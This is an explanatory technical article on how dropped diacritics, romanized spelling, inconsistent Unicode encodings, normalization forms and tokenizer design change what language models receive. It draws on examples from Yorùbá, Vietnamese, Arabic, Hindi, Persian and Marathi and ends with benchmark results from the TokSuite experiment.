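# How missing diacritics, romanized spelling and inconsistent Unicode change what language models understand

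## Diacritics, scripts and the path from keyboard to model

A diacritic is a mark above, below or beside a letter that shows tone, a vowel, stress or a different sound. People often leave diacritics out when they type, and software removes others before the text reaches a model. Many people also romanize their language, which means writing it in Latin letters instead of its usual script. The same sentence can therefore be fully marked, unmarked, romanized, or stored as different character codes that display identically. A large language model takes in text as a sequence of numbers, and each of these forms produces a different sequence.

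Yorùbá, which more than 40 million people speak, mostly in Nigeria and Benin, offers a compact case. The language has three tones. Writers put an acute accent on a high vowel and a grave accent on a low one. A vowel with no accent has a mid tone, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yoruba Sounds and Pronunciation* explains. A dot under *e* or *o* marks a more open vowel. Under these rules five common nouns have five different spellings, and all five turn into *oko* when the marks go:

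| Meaning | Full spelling | Without tone marks | Without any marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| husband | ọkọ | ọkọ | oko |
| hoe | ọkọ́ | ọkọ | oko |
| vehicle | ọkọ̀ | ọkọ | oko |
| spear | ọ̀kọ̀ | ọkọ | oko |
| farm | oko | oko | oko |

A University of Texas textbook, COERLL's *Yorúbà Yémi* (2011), lists the first four nouns side by side. A word list in the UCLA Phonetics Lab Archive gives the same tones for "husband", "hoe" and "motorcar" in phonetic script, but its spelling column has *ọkọ*, without tone marks, for all three. The dictionary entry for the personal name *Ọkọ́ṣẹ́*, "the hoe broke", confirms the tones of "hoe". *Yorùbá in Unicode* (Túbòsún, 2026) is the source for "farm" and also lists a sixth word, *okó*, "penis", that becomes ambiguous without diacritics.

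Context resolves much of this ambiguity, but not all of it. Túbòsún found at least 55 English readings of the unmarked sentence *Baba mi ni oko nla*, including "Father moved inside the big farm" and "My bronze is a big car". A human reader would immediately reject the reading about bronze, but would need the surrounding context to tell whether the sentence is about a big farm or a big car.

The *oko* group is larger than most, but ambiguity of this kind is common in Yorùbá. *Attentive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Diacritic Restoration of Yorùbá Language Text* (Orife, 2018) reports diacritics on 85% of the words in a corpus of about a million words. With all marks removed, 32% of the distinct spellings corresponded to two or more marked spellings. The share was 64% among one-syllable words, which include most Yorùbá verbs. *Yo-ByT5* (Gali and Muhammad, 2026) gives another example, *igba*,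 which can mean a calabash, a garden egg, a period of time or the number two hundred.

### How much the marks matter in different languages

Yorùbá and Vietnamese include diacritics in their standard spelling and use them to tell words apart. According to research that Orife cites, over 90% of Vietnamese words contain diacritics, and some 80% of those are ambiguous without them. But Orife wrote in 2018 that the vast majority of Yorùbá text on computers was in plain ASCII, a character set with only unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) adds that online news, including the BBC's, often omits the marks. Igbo, another tonal language spoken in Nigeria, is conventionally written without tone marks, as *A Situational Speech Synthesizer for Yoruba* (2026) notes.

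Arabic and Hebrew both have signs for vowels, called *tashkīl* in Arabic (where they also show doubled consonants) and *niqqud* in Hebrew. *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs* (Gorman and Pinter, 2024) reports that writers omit these signs except in certain teaching and religious materials. Readers supply the vowels themselves, so fully marked text is the unusual input. Arabic also has dots that distinguish one consonant from another, such as *sīn* from *shīn*. These dots are compulsory, and Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, encodes them as part of the letter.

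French and Italian writers usually type their accents, but a reader can nearly always restore a missing one. Italian *universita* can only be *università*. French *ou* ("or") and *où* ("where") are an exception. A measure called LexDif, the average number of marked forms that correspond to one unmarked form, gives a sense of how common such exceptions are. If removing diacritics never made two words identical, a language would score 1. Orife quotes earlier scores of 1.04 for French, 1.05 for Romanian, 1.21 for Vietnamese and 1.26 for Yorùbá. The score depends on the corpus, and Orife's own Yorùbá text scored 1.47. The average also doesn't show which words become ambiguous. In Romanian, some of them are very common, as described further on.

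### From keyboard to model

Suppose someone wants to write *Bàbá mi ní ọkọ̀ ńlá*, "My father has a big car". The marks on *ọkọ̀* can be lost at several stages before the word reaches a model.

Diacritics can first disappear at the keyboard. On the computer that Túbòsún used in 2001, a writer had to pick marked letters from a symbol menu and could not put a tone mark and an underdot on the same vowel. Dedicated keyboards now exist, including a desktop tool from 2016 and Google's phone keyboard from 2018, but typing all the marks still takes effort. *Visually Grounded Keyword Detection and Localisation for Low-Resource Languages*, a 2023 thesis on speech and images, calls full marking time-consuming, and its Yorùbá dataset has marks only on the 67 keywords needed for evaluation. Gali and Muhammad note that people on social media often type plain letters and rely on context. Others invent spellings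 that imitate the sound in English letters, such as *wayrey* for *wèrè*, "mad person".

Even a careful typist can lose information, because some conventional spellings leave it out. Túbòsún (2026), in *Marking Contour Tones in Yorùbá*, lists personal names in which a falling tone carries the word "not". The usual spelling *Kúpolúyì* reads as "Death took the honourable one", but the name means that Death did not take him. People rarely or never use the spelling that shows this, *Kúùpolúyì*.

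Speech recognition and scanning can introduce diacritic errors before text reaches a language model. *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* (2026), a study of speech recognition for Nigerian languages, scored a Yorùbá recognizer with and without diacritics. The word error rate was 110% higher when diacritics counted, so more than half of the errors came from diacritics alone. *A Survey on Vietnamese Document Analysis and Recognition* (Le, Lam and Nguyen, 2025) describes diacritics in scanned Vietnamese as highly prone to recognition errors, mainly on noisy or degraded pages.

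Once typed, the sentence becomes a series of code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters and to marks that combine with them. The word *ọkọ̀* takes four: one for each *ọ*, one for *k*, and one for the grave accent on the second *ọ*. The accent needs its own code point because Unicode has no single code point for *ọ̀*, although it has one for *é*. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing code points as bytes, *ọkọ̀* takes nine bytes and *oko* takes three.

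Storage and transfer can damage a correctly typed word. In 2018 Túbòsún wrote an article for the Nigerian newspaper *The Guardian*, and in the printed version every tone-marked vowel came out as a box or an unrecognizable character. The same text displayed correctly on a blog. At the British Library, cataloguers whose software lacked the Yorùbá letters used the closest-looking marks they could find, such as the ogonek, a small hook used in Polish. The result looks almost right but has a different code point, so a search with the standard letter misses the record.

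PDF files cause a subtler version of the problem. Text extracted from COERLL's textbook has *ækæ* for "husband" and *ækö* for "vehicle", apparently because the book's font draws Yorùbá letters in code positions that belong to other characters. *NEUROGRAF v1* (Rotaru, 2026), an account of building Romanian language models from scratch, reports similar damage in published court rulings. About 4% of that text had lost all its diacritics, but 17% had few or none, probably because of the tools that extracted it from PDFs.

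Cleaning software then prepares the text for training or for a particular task, and it often removes diacritics deliberately. The cleaning script in *Arabic Dialect Classification using RNNs, Transformers, and Large Language Models* (2025) strips them "to eliminate redundancy" and unifies variants of the same letter. That is defensible for Arabic, where most text has few marks, but the same step would reduce the word for the father's car to *oko*. The cleaning rules in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) are more careful. They explicitly protect *ĩ* and *ũ*, which are separate vowels in Kikuyu, merge only verified equivalents, and reject a line when nobody can tell what a damaged symbol was.

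Cleaning cannot restore diacritics that writers never typed. In Rotaru's Romanian training corpus, 20.8% of the text has essentially no diacritics. The share is 27.3% in the largest web source and 0.23% in Wikipedia, so a developer's choice of sources largely determines how much of the model's training data lacks them.

Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into units for a model, first run the text through a normalizer. The normalizer may only convert equivalent code-point sequences to one standard form, which keeps the diacritics, or it may also strip them. Gorman and Pinter describe the standard way to strip them, which is to separate each letter from its marks and then delete every character that Unicode classes as a non-spacing mark. Hugging Face's widely used tokenizers library supports this method. It does not change letters that Unicode has no rule for splitting, such as Polish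 *ł*. The original "uncased" versions of BERT, an influential language model from Google, were trained on text stripped in this way. So was GreekBERT, although Modern Greek uses the accent to distinguish *νόμος* ("law") from *νομός* ("county").

Stripping diacritics at this stage is sometimes harmless. *Climbing the Ladder* (2026), a Sicilian translation project, uses a tokenizer that folds accented letters to plain ASCII. It also measured how such folding, combined with expanding contracted words, affected an existing translation model. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 30.67 on raw text and 30.61 on the processed text, a difference too small to be meaningful. In Yorùbá, the same folding would delete distinctions that the spelling is meant to show. Users often cannot find out how their text is treated because, as Gorman and Pinter observe, even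 detailed model documentation may not say how developers prepared the training data.

The tokenizer then splits the remaining text into tokens, units that are often parts of words and that the model reads as single items. Its vocabulary is fixed and learned from a sample of text. Sequences that were frequent in that sample became single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several shorter ones, in the extreme case single bytes. This splitting is usually measured by fertility, the average number of tokens per word. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that, with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, the median African language in the study had 1.88 times the fertility of English on translations of the same sentences. Diacritics are only one possible cause of the gap, since the languages also differ in word structure, script and how much of their text was used to build the vocabulary.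 Tokenization doesn't remove diacritics, but a diacritic can change where a word is split, as discussed in the section on tokenizers.

The model receives a list of token numbers and looks up a learned set of values for each. It doesn't receive an image of the text, so it can connect two strings that look the same on screen but are encoded differently only through what it learned in training. Without its marks, *oko* produces the same tokens whether the writer meant a husband or a spear.

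### Merging and splitting

These losses and changes create two opposite problems, which Rotaru calls merging and splitting. Merging occurs when dropped marks leave different words with the same spelling. Romanian *fată* means "a girl" and *fata* means "the girl", but without the mark both are *fata*. In splitting, one word appears under several spellings or encodings that a model must learn to recognize as the same word. The Yorùbá word for "vehicle" can reach a model as *ọkọ̀*, *ọkọ* or *oko*, or with a short vertical line under the vowels instead of a dot. Some library records still use this older form, in which the line has its own code point.

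Rotaru measured one effect of merging by comparing Romanian texts with and without diacritics, of similar length and from the same source. The texts without diacritics had between 2.4% and 5% fewer distinct word forms. This range understates the effect of merging because it counts only the spellings that disappeared, not the new ambiguity in those that remain. However, in two of the three sources, the texts with and without diacritics came from different websites, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with diacritics. Splitting occurs even in carefully prepared research material. Gali and Muhammad found that 3.56% of the underdots in a standard test set for Yorùbá diacritics used non-standard code points.

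A corpus with inconsistent marking has both problems, and they require a model to learn contradictory things. To cope with splitting, it should learn that *ă* and *a* are usually the same letter typed with more or less care. To cope with merging, it should learn that the choice between them sometimes determines the meaning. The spelling alone does not show which case applies. Merging also limits what a model can write. *Natural language processing for African languages* notes that a translation system may learn to turn unmarked Yorùbá into correct English, but it cannot produce correct Yorùbá if its training data had no marks.

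Neither problem produces an error message. Merged text is still a valid string, so every program on the path accepts it, and the tokenizer has tokens for it. Splitting leaves two valid versions of the same text. Gorman and Pinter note that ordinary string comparison treats the two encodings of *é* as unequal, which is a normal result for a computer. Túbòsún found that a search for "Kólá Túbòsún" brings up different pages from a search for "Kola Tubosun", and there is no warning that the other set exists. A model likewise produces fluent text from whatever tokens it gets.

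Boxes and replacement characters are easier to deal with, because a filter can find them and reject the line. That wouldn't work for *oko*, which in a Yorùbá text may be the correctly spelled word for "farm" or the word for "vehicle" with its marks missing.

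## Identical-looking text with different Unicode encodings

When a writer leaves out a tone mark, software can only guess what it was. Differences in encoding are easier to repair because no part of the word is missing, and a short program can convert every version to the same code points. This conversion, called Unicode normalization, has four forms, two of which discard information. Developers often combine it with a step that deletes diacritics.

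### Canonical equivalence and the four forms

Many letters with diacritics have more than one encoding. The letter *é* can be one code point (U+00E9) or a plain *e* (U+0065) followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301). The digits after "U+" are the code point's number in base 16. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) sets the rules for handling such cases. Two sequences are canonically equivalent if they represent the same character and should always look and behave the same when software displays them correctly. Compatibility equivalence is looser and links characters that share a basic meaning but may look different, such as the superscript in *i⁹* and an ordinary 9.

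| Form | Letters and marks at the end | Compatibility characters |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | composed where possible | kept |
| NFD | separate | kept |
| NFKC | composed where possible | replaced |
| NFKD | separate | replaced |

To convert a string to NFC, a program first replaces every composed character with its parts, repeating until no character can be split further. It then sorts the marks that follow each letter by a number called the canonical combining class, lowest first. This number is usually 220 for a mark below the letter and 230 for a mark above it. Finally, the program works through the string from the start, replacing a letter and a following mark with a single code point wherever one exists for the pair. NFD stops after the sorting. NFKC and NFKD follow the same steps as NFC and NFD, except that the first step also replaces compatibility characters.

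Sorting never swaps two marks with the same number, because their order is visible. An *e* with a grave accent above a macron looks different from one with the accent below the macron. A dot below the letter and an accent above it don't touch, so they look the same whichever was typed first, and sorting puts them in a fixed order.

None of the four normalization forms changes plain ASCII text, so a developer who tests only on unaccented English will never see them change anything. NFC also leaves text unchanged if it uses only Latin-1, an older character set that covers most Western European letters, so a French *é* typed as one code point stays as it is. Yorùbá and Vietnamese need letters outside Latin-1, so NFC can change text in those languages.

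### Vietnamese ộ and Yorùbá ọ́

Each of these letters is an *o* with a dot below and another mark above. In Vietnamese, unlike in Yorùbá, the dot shows the tone and the upper mark shows the vowel. Unicode has a single code point for *ộ*, U+1ED9, but no single code point for *ọ́*. The table gives the main ways to encode each letter, with the UTF-8 bytes in hexadecimal.

| Sequence | ộ: code points | ộ: bytes | ọ́: code points | ọ́: bytes |
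|---|---|---|---|---|
| one code point | U+1ED9 | E1 BB 99 | none | none |
| *ọ*, then upper mark | U+1ECD U+0302 | E1 BB 8D CC 82 | U+1ECD U+0301 | E1 BB 8D CC 81 |
| *ô* or *ó*, then dot | U+00F4 U+0323 | C3 B4 CC A3 | U+00F3 U+0323 | C3 B3 CC A3 |
| *o*, dot, upper mark | U+006F U+0323 U+0302 | 6F CC A3 CC 82 | U+006F U+0323 U+0301 | 6F CC A3 CC 81 |
| *o*, upper mark, dot | U+006F U+0302 U+0323 | 6F CC 82 CC A3 | U+006F U+0301 U+0323 | 6F CC 81 CC A3 |

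Suppose a Vietnamese keyboard produces *ô* and then adds the tone mark, a dot below, so the file contains U+00F4 U+0323. Decomposition splits this into *o*, circumflex and dot. Sorting moves the dot (combining class 220) ahead of the circumflex (230). Composition joins *o* and the dot into *ọ*, U+1ECD, and then *ọ* and the circumflex into *ộ*, U+1ED9. The result is one code point, which takes three bytes in UTF-8. Every other sequence in the *ộ* column normalizes to the same code point.

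Suppose a Yorùbá typist enters *ó* and then a dot, U+00F3 U+0323. Decomposition and sorting give *o*, dot, acute accent. Composition then joins *o* and the dot into *ọ*, but the accent stays separate because no single code point exists for *ọ* with an acute accent. The NFC form is U+1ECD U+0301, which takes five bytes, one more than the typist's version, because NFC is designed to produce a unique result, not the shortest one. In NFD the same letter is three code points, as in the table's fourth row.

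The Yoruba word *ọ̀kọ̀*, "spear", has two vowels with both a dot below and a grave accent. Each vowel has at least four encodings, so at least 16 different strings display as the same word. A single keyboard normally produces only one of these strings, but they get mixed when a developer combines text from several sources.

Adding a code point for *ọ́* to Unicode would not help. Text normalized under one version of the standard has to stay normalized under all later versions, so NFC would keep using the current two code points. The Unicode Consortium gives the same explanation for a hypothetical *Q* with a caron.

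Joining normalized strings can also produce text that isn't normalized. If one string ends in *â* and the next begins with a combining dot below, the two characters must be combined into *ậ*. Software that assembles a prompt from several pieces should therefore normalize after joining them.

### Mixed encodings in Hindi and Arabic data

Even corpora prepared by specialists can contain inconsistent encoding. Gorman and Pinter found the Hindi word बाढ़ (*bāṛh*, "flood") encoded in two ways in the Hindi Dependency Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences. The word's last letter has a dot called a nukta, which changes the consonant. Some instances encode this letter as the single code point U+095D, and others encode it as the undotted letter, U+0922, followed by a combining nukta, U+093C.

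They tested whether this mattered to a parser, a program that works out which word in a sentence depends on which. They retrained the existing parser UDPipe on the original treebank, then again after converting both the training and test data to NFKC, with all other settings the same. The labelled attachment score, the percentage of words for which the parser finds both the right governing word and the right grammatical relation, rose from 87.09 to 87.38, which removed about 2.25% of the errors. The gain is small, and the paper gives only one score for each condition, with no measure of variation between training runs. NFKC would also have changed any compatibility characters in the treebank, so the nukta may not account for all of the gain. But normalization takes almost no effort, and the parser plausibly improved because it no longer had to learn two versions of the same word separately.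 The treebank's maintainers have since marked the inconsistency as fixed.

All four Unicode normalization forms split U+095D into a letter and a nukta, although the paper describes NFKC as composing them. U+095D is on a list of composition exclusions, which are characters that normalization takes apart and never puts back together. The Unicode Consortium's *Provisional Unicode Named Character Sequences* (2020) includes it, as U+0922 U+093C, among 19 letters from Indian scripts that stay decomposed "even in NFC". Three of them are Bengali letters, which Bangla uses. The error doesn't change the experiment's result, since composing or decomposing would leave only one spelling. It does matter to anyone who builds a vocabulary or a search list by hand, because an entry that contains U+095D will never match normalized text.

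The exclusions look odd next to *é*, which NFC composes. Martin (2025), on the Unicode mailing list, explained that NFC was mainly meant to match existing text. For Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the experts consulted at the time favoured the separate nukta. Charlotte Buff suggested in the same discussion that they did so because ISCII, an earlier Indian standard, had encoded it separately.

Gorman and Pinter give an Arabic example in which only the order of the marks differs. The word عدّة (*ʿidda*, "number") has two marks on its second consonant: a *fatḥa* for the vowel *a*, and a *shadda*, which doubles the consonant. The *fatḥa* comes first in the Prague Arabic Dependency Treebank (U+064E U+0651), and the *shadda* comes first in the Arabic Broadcast News Transcripts. The two versions look identical, but they don't match when a program compares them as strings. Gorman and Pinter did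 not measure the effect on a model, but training data that combined both corpora without normalizing them would have this split in every word that has a doubled consonant with a vowel mark.

All four normalization forms put the vowel mark *fatḥa* before *shadda*, because *fatḥa* has combining class 30 and *shadda* has 33. Readers of Arabic, however, think of the *shadda* as closer to the letter. A working draft of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Arabic Mark Rendering* (2023) therefore recommends that display software temporarily reorder the marks when rendering them and leave the stored text unchanged.

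In Hebrew, sorting can remove a distinction that some scholarly texts need. The vowel points *patah* and *hiriq* have different combining classes even though they affect each other's position on the page, so normalization treats a *patah* followed by a *hiriq* as equivalent to the reverse order. The Unicode Consortium explains that an editor can prevent the swap by inserting an invisible character, the combining grapheme joiner, between them.

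### Why stripping by category goes wrong

The usual stripping method, as described earlier, decomposes text and then deletes every character in Unicode's category of nonspacing marks. This category reflects how a character is stored and displayed. It does not indicate whether a spelling can do without the mark, so the same rule has very different effects in different languages:

| Language | Original | After stripping |
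|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | đường, "road" | đuong |
| Polish | łódź, "boat" | łodz |
| Arabic | سأل (*saʾala*), "he asked" | سال (*sāla*), "it flowed" |
| Hindi | फूल (*phūl*), "flower" | फल (*phal*), "fruit" |
| Hindi | पानी (*pānī*), "water" | पानी, unchanged |

Stripping leaves the strokes in *đ* and *ł* because Unicode does not decompose these letters, partly because, according to the Unicode Consortium, a generic stroke would not specify which part of the letter it crosses. The horn on Vietnamese *ư* and *ơ* does decompose, so stripping removes it. The word for "road" becomes *đuong*, which is neither correct Vietnamese nor what people write when they leave out diacritics, *duong*. A researcher who makes an "unmarked" Vietnamese test set this way is testing a model on text that hardly anyone types. Gorman and Pinter describe a more aggressive method, from Náplava and colleagues (2018),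 that uses the characters' official names. The method replaces *ł* with *l* because "Latin small letter L with stroke" begins with "Latin small letter L".

In Arabic, the rule deletes too much. It keeps the consonant dots but removes the hamza, a sign for the glottal stop that standard spelling requires. r12a's *Arabic script homographs* (2023) lists the letters affected, including أ (U+0623), which is canonically equivalent to a plain alif plus a combining hamza. Unicode puts the combining hamza in the same category as the optional vowel signs, so a developer who only wants to remove vowel signs also turns "he asked" into "it flowed". The letter ئ decomposes into a *yāʾ* and a combining hamza. Fonts hide the two dots of a *yāʾ* when it carries a hamza, so deleting the hamza makes the dots appear, and the reader sees ي.

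Hindi writes most vowels as signs attached to a consonant. Signs above or below the consonant, such as the *ū* in *phūl*, are nonspacing marks, which stripping removes. Signs that take up room to its left or right, such as the *ā* and *ī* in *pānī*, belong to another category, which stripping keeps. A consonant without a vowel sign normally has a short *a*, so *phūl* becomes a different real word when it loses its *ū*. Stripping also deletes the nukta, the signs for nasal vowels, and the virama, which shows that a consonant has no vowel. The section on normalizing text covers whether to strip marks at all.

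### What NFKC destroys, and what no form repairs

NFC and NFD always produce text that is canonically equivalent to the original, but NFKC and NFKD may not, because they also turn the ligature *ﬁ* into *fi*, circled digits into ordinary ones and non-breaking spaces into plain spaces. Much of this is useful. Japanese katakana exist in half-width and full-width versions, and some older files use separate code points for the shapes Arabic letters take at the start, middle and end of a word. NFKC converts these variants of a character to a single standard form.

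In other cases the formatting carries meaning. NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25 and 1¼ into 11⁄4. It also turns a script *H* into a plain *H*, though the two can stand for different things in mathematics. For this reason the Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text. It compares NFKC to converting everything to lower case, which helps with searching but is a poor way to store a document. NFKC can also introduce spelling mistakes. Kazakh in Arabic script writes one of its vowels as a high hamza followed by an alif. Unicode also has a single compatibility character for this pair, but r12a notes that its decomposition puts the hamza after the alif instead of before it.

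NFKC does not unify all look-alikes, because Unicode defines compatibility equivalence character by character and leaves many of them out. A Latin *a* and a Cyrillic *а* remain different under every normalization form, as do the Romanian *ș* with a comma and *ş* with a cedilla, and the Yorùbá *ọ* with a dot and the older *o̩* with a vertical line. The Uyghur vowel letter ۇ can look exactly like the Arabic letter *wāw* with the sign for short *u*. Normalization is right to keep these two apart, because they belong to different languages and represent different sounds. A developer who wants a single spelling for the Romanian or Yorùbá pair has to add a replacement rule for that language.

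### Zero-width characters

Two invisible characters control how neighbouring letters connect. The zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, keeps apart letters that would normally join, and the zero-width joiner, U+200D, indicates that a letter should take a connected shape. All four Unicode normalization forms preserve both characters, but cleaning scripts often remove them because invisible characters look unnecessary. Gorman and Pinter mention scripts that delete everything in Unicode's C category, which includes both.

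In Persian the non-joiner marks a boundary inside a word, and Iran's national character standard calls it a "pseudo space". It distinguishes نامه‌ای (*nāme-i*, "a letter") from نام‌های (*nām-hā-ye*, "names of"), which have the same letters in the same order and differ only in where the non-joiner appears. If a program deletes it, both become نامهای. Dropping tone marks merges words in Yorùbá in the same way, except that the character lost in Persian is invisible.

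In Indian scripts, the joiner and non-joiner control how a group of consonants looks. The Hindi sequence *k* + virama + *ṣ* normally fuses into one shape, क्ष. With a joiner after the virama, the *k* appears as a half-letter, and with a non-joiner it appears whole, with a visible virama. Often the difference is only stylistic, but in Marathi it can change the word. दर्‍या, with a joiner, means "valleys", and दर्या, without one, means "sea". Marathi text can also encode the special *r* in "valleys" with a different letter, U+0931, and no joiner. Normalization does not make the two encodings identical.

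The Unicode Consortium says that spell-checkers and search tools should ordinarily ignore the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, but warns against filtering them blindly in Indian scripts. Such filtering seems to have harmed at least one widely used model, Google's multilingual mT5. Gorman and Pinter cite research by Kirov and colleagues (2024) showing that mT5's vocabulary contains neither character, even though Malayalam and Telugu text uses the non-joiner and Marathi and Sinhala text uses the joiner. Gorman and Pinter presume that an overzealous cleaning step removed both characters from the training data.

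### Which tokenizers normalize

Tokenizers differ in whether and how they normalize text before splitting it. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. These tokenizers come from existing systems and vary in Unicode normalization, among other things. Those of Alibaba's Qwen-3 and Cohere's Aya appear to use NFC, while that of XGLM, an older multilingual model from Meta, appears to use NFKC. The tokenizers of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.2 appear to have no normalization step. Other releases from the same companies may differ.

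A tokenizer without normalization must give each encoding of *ọ́* a different token sequence if it is to reproduce any input exactly. If two encodings shared a sequence, there would be no way to know which one to restore. A model with such a tokenizer therefore receives at least four versions of *ọ́*. A tokenizer that applies NFC gives all four the same tokens, so the model gets no information about which one the user typed. This is usually an advantage, but it is a problem if the task is to copy a file name exactly or to explain why two names that look the same do not match.

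A normalization setting in a tokenizer's files has an effect only if the software that runs the model applies it. The surest check is to encode U+1ECD U+0301 and U+00F3 U+0323 with that software and compare the resulting token numbers. If they match, the software normalizes the text. If they differ, the application has to normalize text before sending it. Comparing the single-character ligature *ﬁ* with the two letters *fi* in the same way shows whether the software also replaces compatibility characters.

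Gorman and Pinter point out that models that read single bytes or characters instead of using a learned vocabulary are also exposed to inconsistent encoding, although they may cope with it better. The bytes for *ọ́* differ between the four encodings, as the table above shows. Models that read an image of the text could avoid this problem if no earlier program has removed the marks.

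## How tokenizers handle marked and unmarked text

A tokenizer can split a correctly typed and encoded word into more pieces than the same word without its marks. This happens because tokenizers break up rare strings, and in many languages the fully marked spelling is less common.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a file-compression method. Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues describe the procedure in *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025). A program splits the training text into single bytes. It then counts every pair of neighbouring units, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever that pair occurs, and repeats both steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. To tokenize new text, it applies the same joins in the order it learned them.

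Suppose a tiny training text contains *oko* eight times, *oke* (*òkè*, "hill", without its marks) three times, and the fully marked *ọkọ̀*, "vehicle", once:

| Join | New token | Times the pair occurs | Tokens in *oko* | Tokens in *ọkọ̀* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | none | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | ok | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | oko | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | oke | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | first two bytes of *ọ* | 2 | 1 | 7 |
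| 5 | *ọ* | 2 | 1 | 5 |

After two joins, the unmarked word is a single token, while the marked one is still nine separate bytes. The program joins the bytes of *ọ* only after it has joined all the more frequent pairs. Real vocabularies usually hold tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so they often include common marked letters such as *é*. Whole marked words are less likely to be included, because the spellings that most people type are more frequent and are added first.

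In text that a tokenizer's training data covers well, nearly every word is a single token. Schmidt and colleagues trained BPE tokenizers on a large, mostly English collection and found that well over 90% of words and similar chunks became single tokens. A diacritic can cause a word to be split. Altıntaş and colleagues give the Turkish example *ineğin* ("the cow's"), which some people misspell as *inekin*. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the correct word into *ine*, *ğ* and *in*, but the misspelling into only *ine* and *kin*. The tokenizer of BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, also splits the *ğ* itself in two. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer replaces the whole correct word with its marker for unknown words, so the model cannot distinguish it from any other word outside its vocabulary.

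### Rules that cut a mark off its letter

Before BPE begins, most tokenizers use a pre-tokenization rule to split the text into chunks such as words, numbers and punctuation. BPE never joins tokens from different chunks. If the rule separates a letter from its mark, no token can contain both, however often they occur together.

Schmidt and colleagues point out that the rules GPT-2 and GPT-4 use to divide text into chunks both split words at combining marks. The rules define a word as an unbroken run of characters in Unicode's letter category, which excludes combining marks. GPT-2's rule therefore splits the Yorùbá word *ọ̀kọ̀*, "spear", into four chunks: *ọ*, a grave accent, *kọ*, and another grave accent. GPT-4's rule allows one character that is not a letter, such as an opening bracket, at the front of a word. This produces three chunks, but it attaches the first accent to the *kọ* that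 follows it instead of the *ọ* it belongs to.

Vowel signs have the same effect in Arabic script. GPT-2's rule keeps the word كتب (*kataba*, "he wrote") as one chunk when it has no vowel signs, but splits it into six when the three short *a* signs are added (كَتَبَ).

NFC normalization combines a letter and its marks into one code point for *é* and for Vietnamese letters, but it leaves the grave accent in *ọ̀* and Arabic vowel signs as separate code points. Schmidt and colleagues propose a better rule that treats a letter and any marks after it as one unit. The rule works for every script and leaves the text unchanged. Their experiments measured how compactly the new tokenizer encodes text, so they don't show how much a language model would gain from it.

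### Fragmentation and byte-level models

When a familiar token breaks into rare pieces, the model has to work out the word from parts that it has seldom seen together.

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) corrupted English text by either replacing random characters or deleting random words, then measured how much the token sequence changed. At the same rate of corruption, replacing characters changed it 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words. Part of this gap arises because the rate is per character for replacement but per word for deletion. At a 10% rate, deletion removes one word in ten, while replacement affects about 41% of five-letter words.

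Their comparison of nine models that turn sentences into numerical summaries is more informative. When words were removed, the models lost accuracy at nearly the same rate, with a variation of about 2% between them. When characters were replaced, the variation was 14%. Models that shared a tokenizer had more similar losses, and a model that reads single characters lost less accuracy than the rest. Among 18 large language models, the gap was smaller, with a variation of 2.0% for removed words and 4.8% for replaced characters. Tone marks and vowel signs also break up tokens, but unlike the random wrong letters in these tests, they carry information.

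One way to avoid fragmentation is to have no learned vocabulary. Google's ByT5 reads text one byte at a time and has only 259 tokens, so changing a character alters only a few bytes. How much this helps with diacritics depends on the encoding. In NFC, *ọkọ̀* and *oko* share only the byte for *k*, because the single code point for *ọ* has no bytes in common with a plain *o*. In NFD, the bytes of *oko* are all present, with the marks in between. Vowel signs in Arabic script always have their own code points, so adding them leaves the bytes of the original word in place. A byte-level model should therefore cope particularly well with vowel-marked Farsi, which TokSuite tests.

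### The TokSuite experiment

The 14 TokSuite models all use the Llama architecture and have about a billion parameters, not counting the table that stores values for each token. They start from the same initial values, and each was trained on about 100 billion tokens of text: 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Only the tokenizer differs by design, but changing it also changes the model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) note in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* that the total size ranges from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, because a larger vocabulary needs a larger table. Since every model had the same token budget, the ByT5 version was trained on 100 gigabytes of text and the XGLM version on 477.

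The benchmark starts from 40 easy questions in each of the five languages, such as "The capital of France is", with four possible answers. Altıntaş and colleagues kept only questions that more than 70% of their models answered correctly. Native speakers translated them and wrote altered versions of the kind that real users produce. With additional sets for arithmetic and science, the benchmark has 4,941 items. A model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

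drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) ÷ accuracy on original questions

Average accuracy on the original Farsi questions was 0.78, so a relative drop of 0.41 leaves about 0.46. Random guessing would score 0.25, a relative drop of roughly 0.7 in Farsi and Chinese. The last column below shows the approximate accuracy after each change.

| Change to the text | Average drop | Range across tokenizers | Accuracy left |
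|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi with vowel marks added | 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Chinese in Pinyin, with tone marks | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Chinese in Pinyin, without tone marks | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Farsi in Latin letters | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Italian with wrong accents (*é* for *è*) | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Italian typed on an English keyboard | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.66 |
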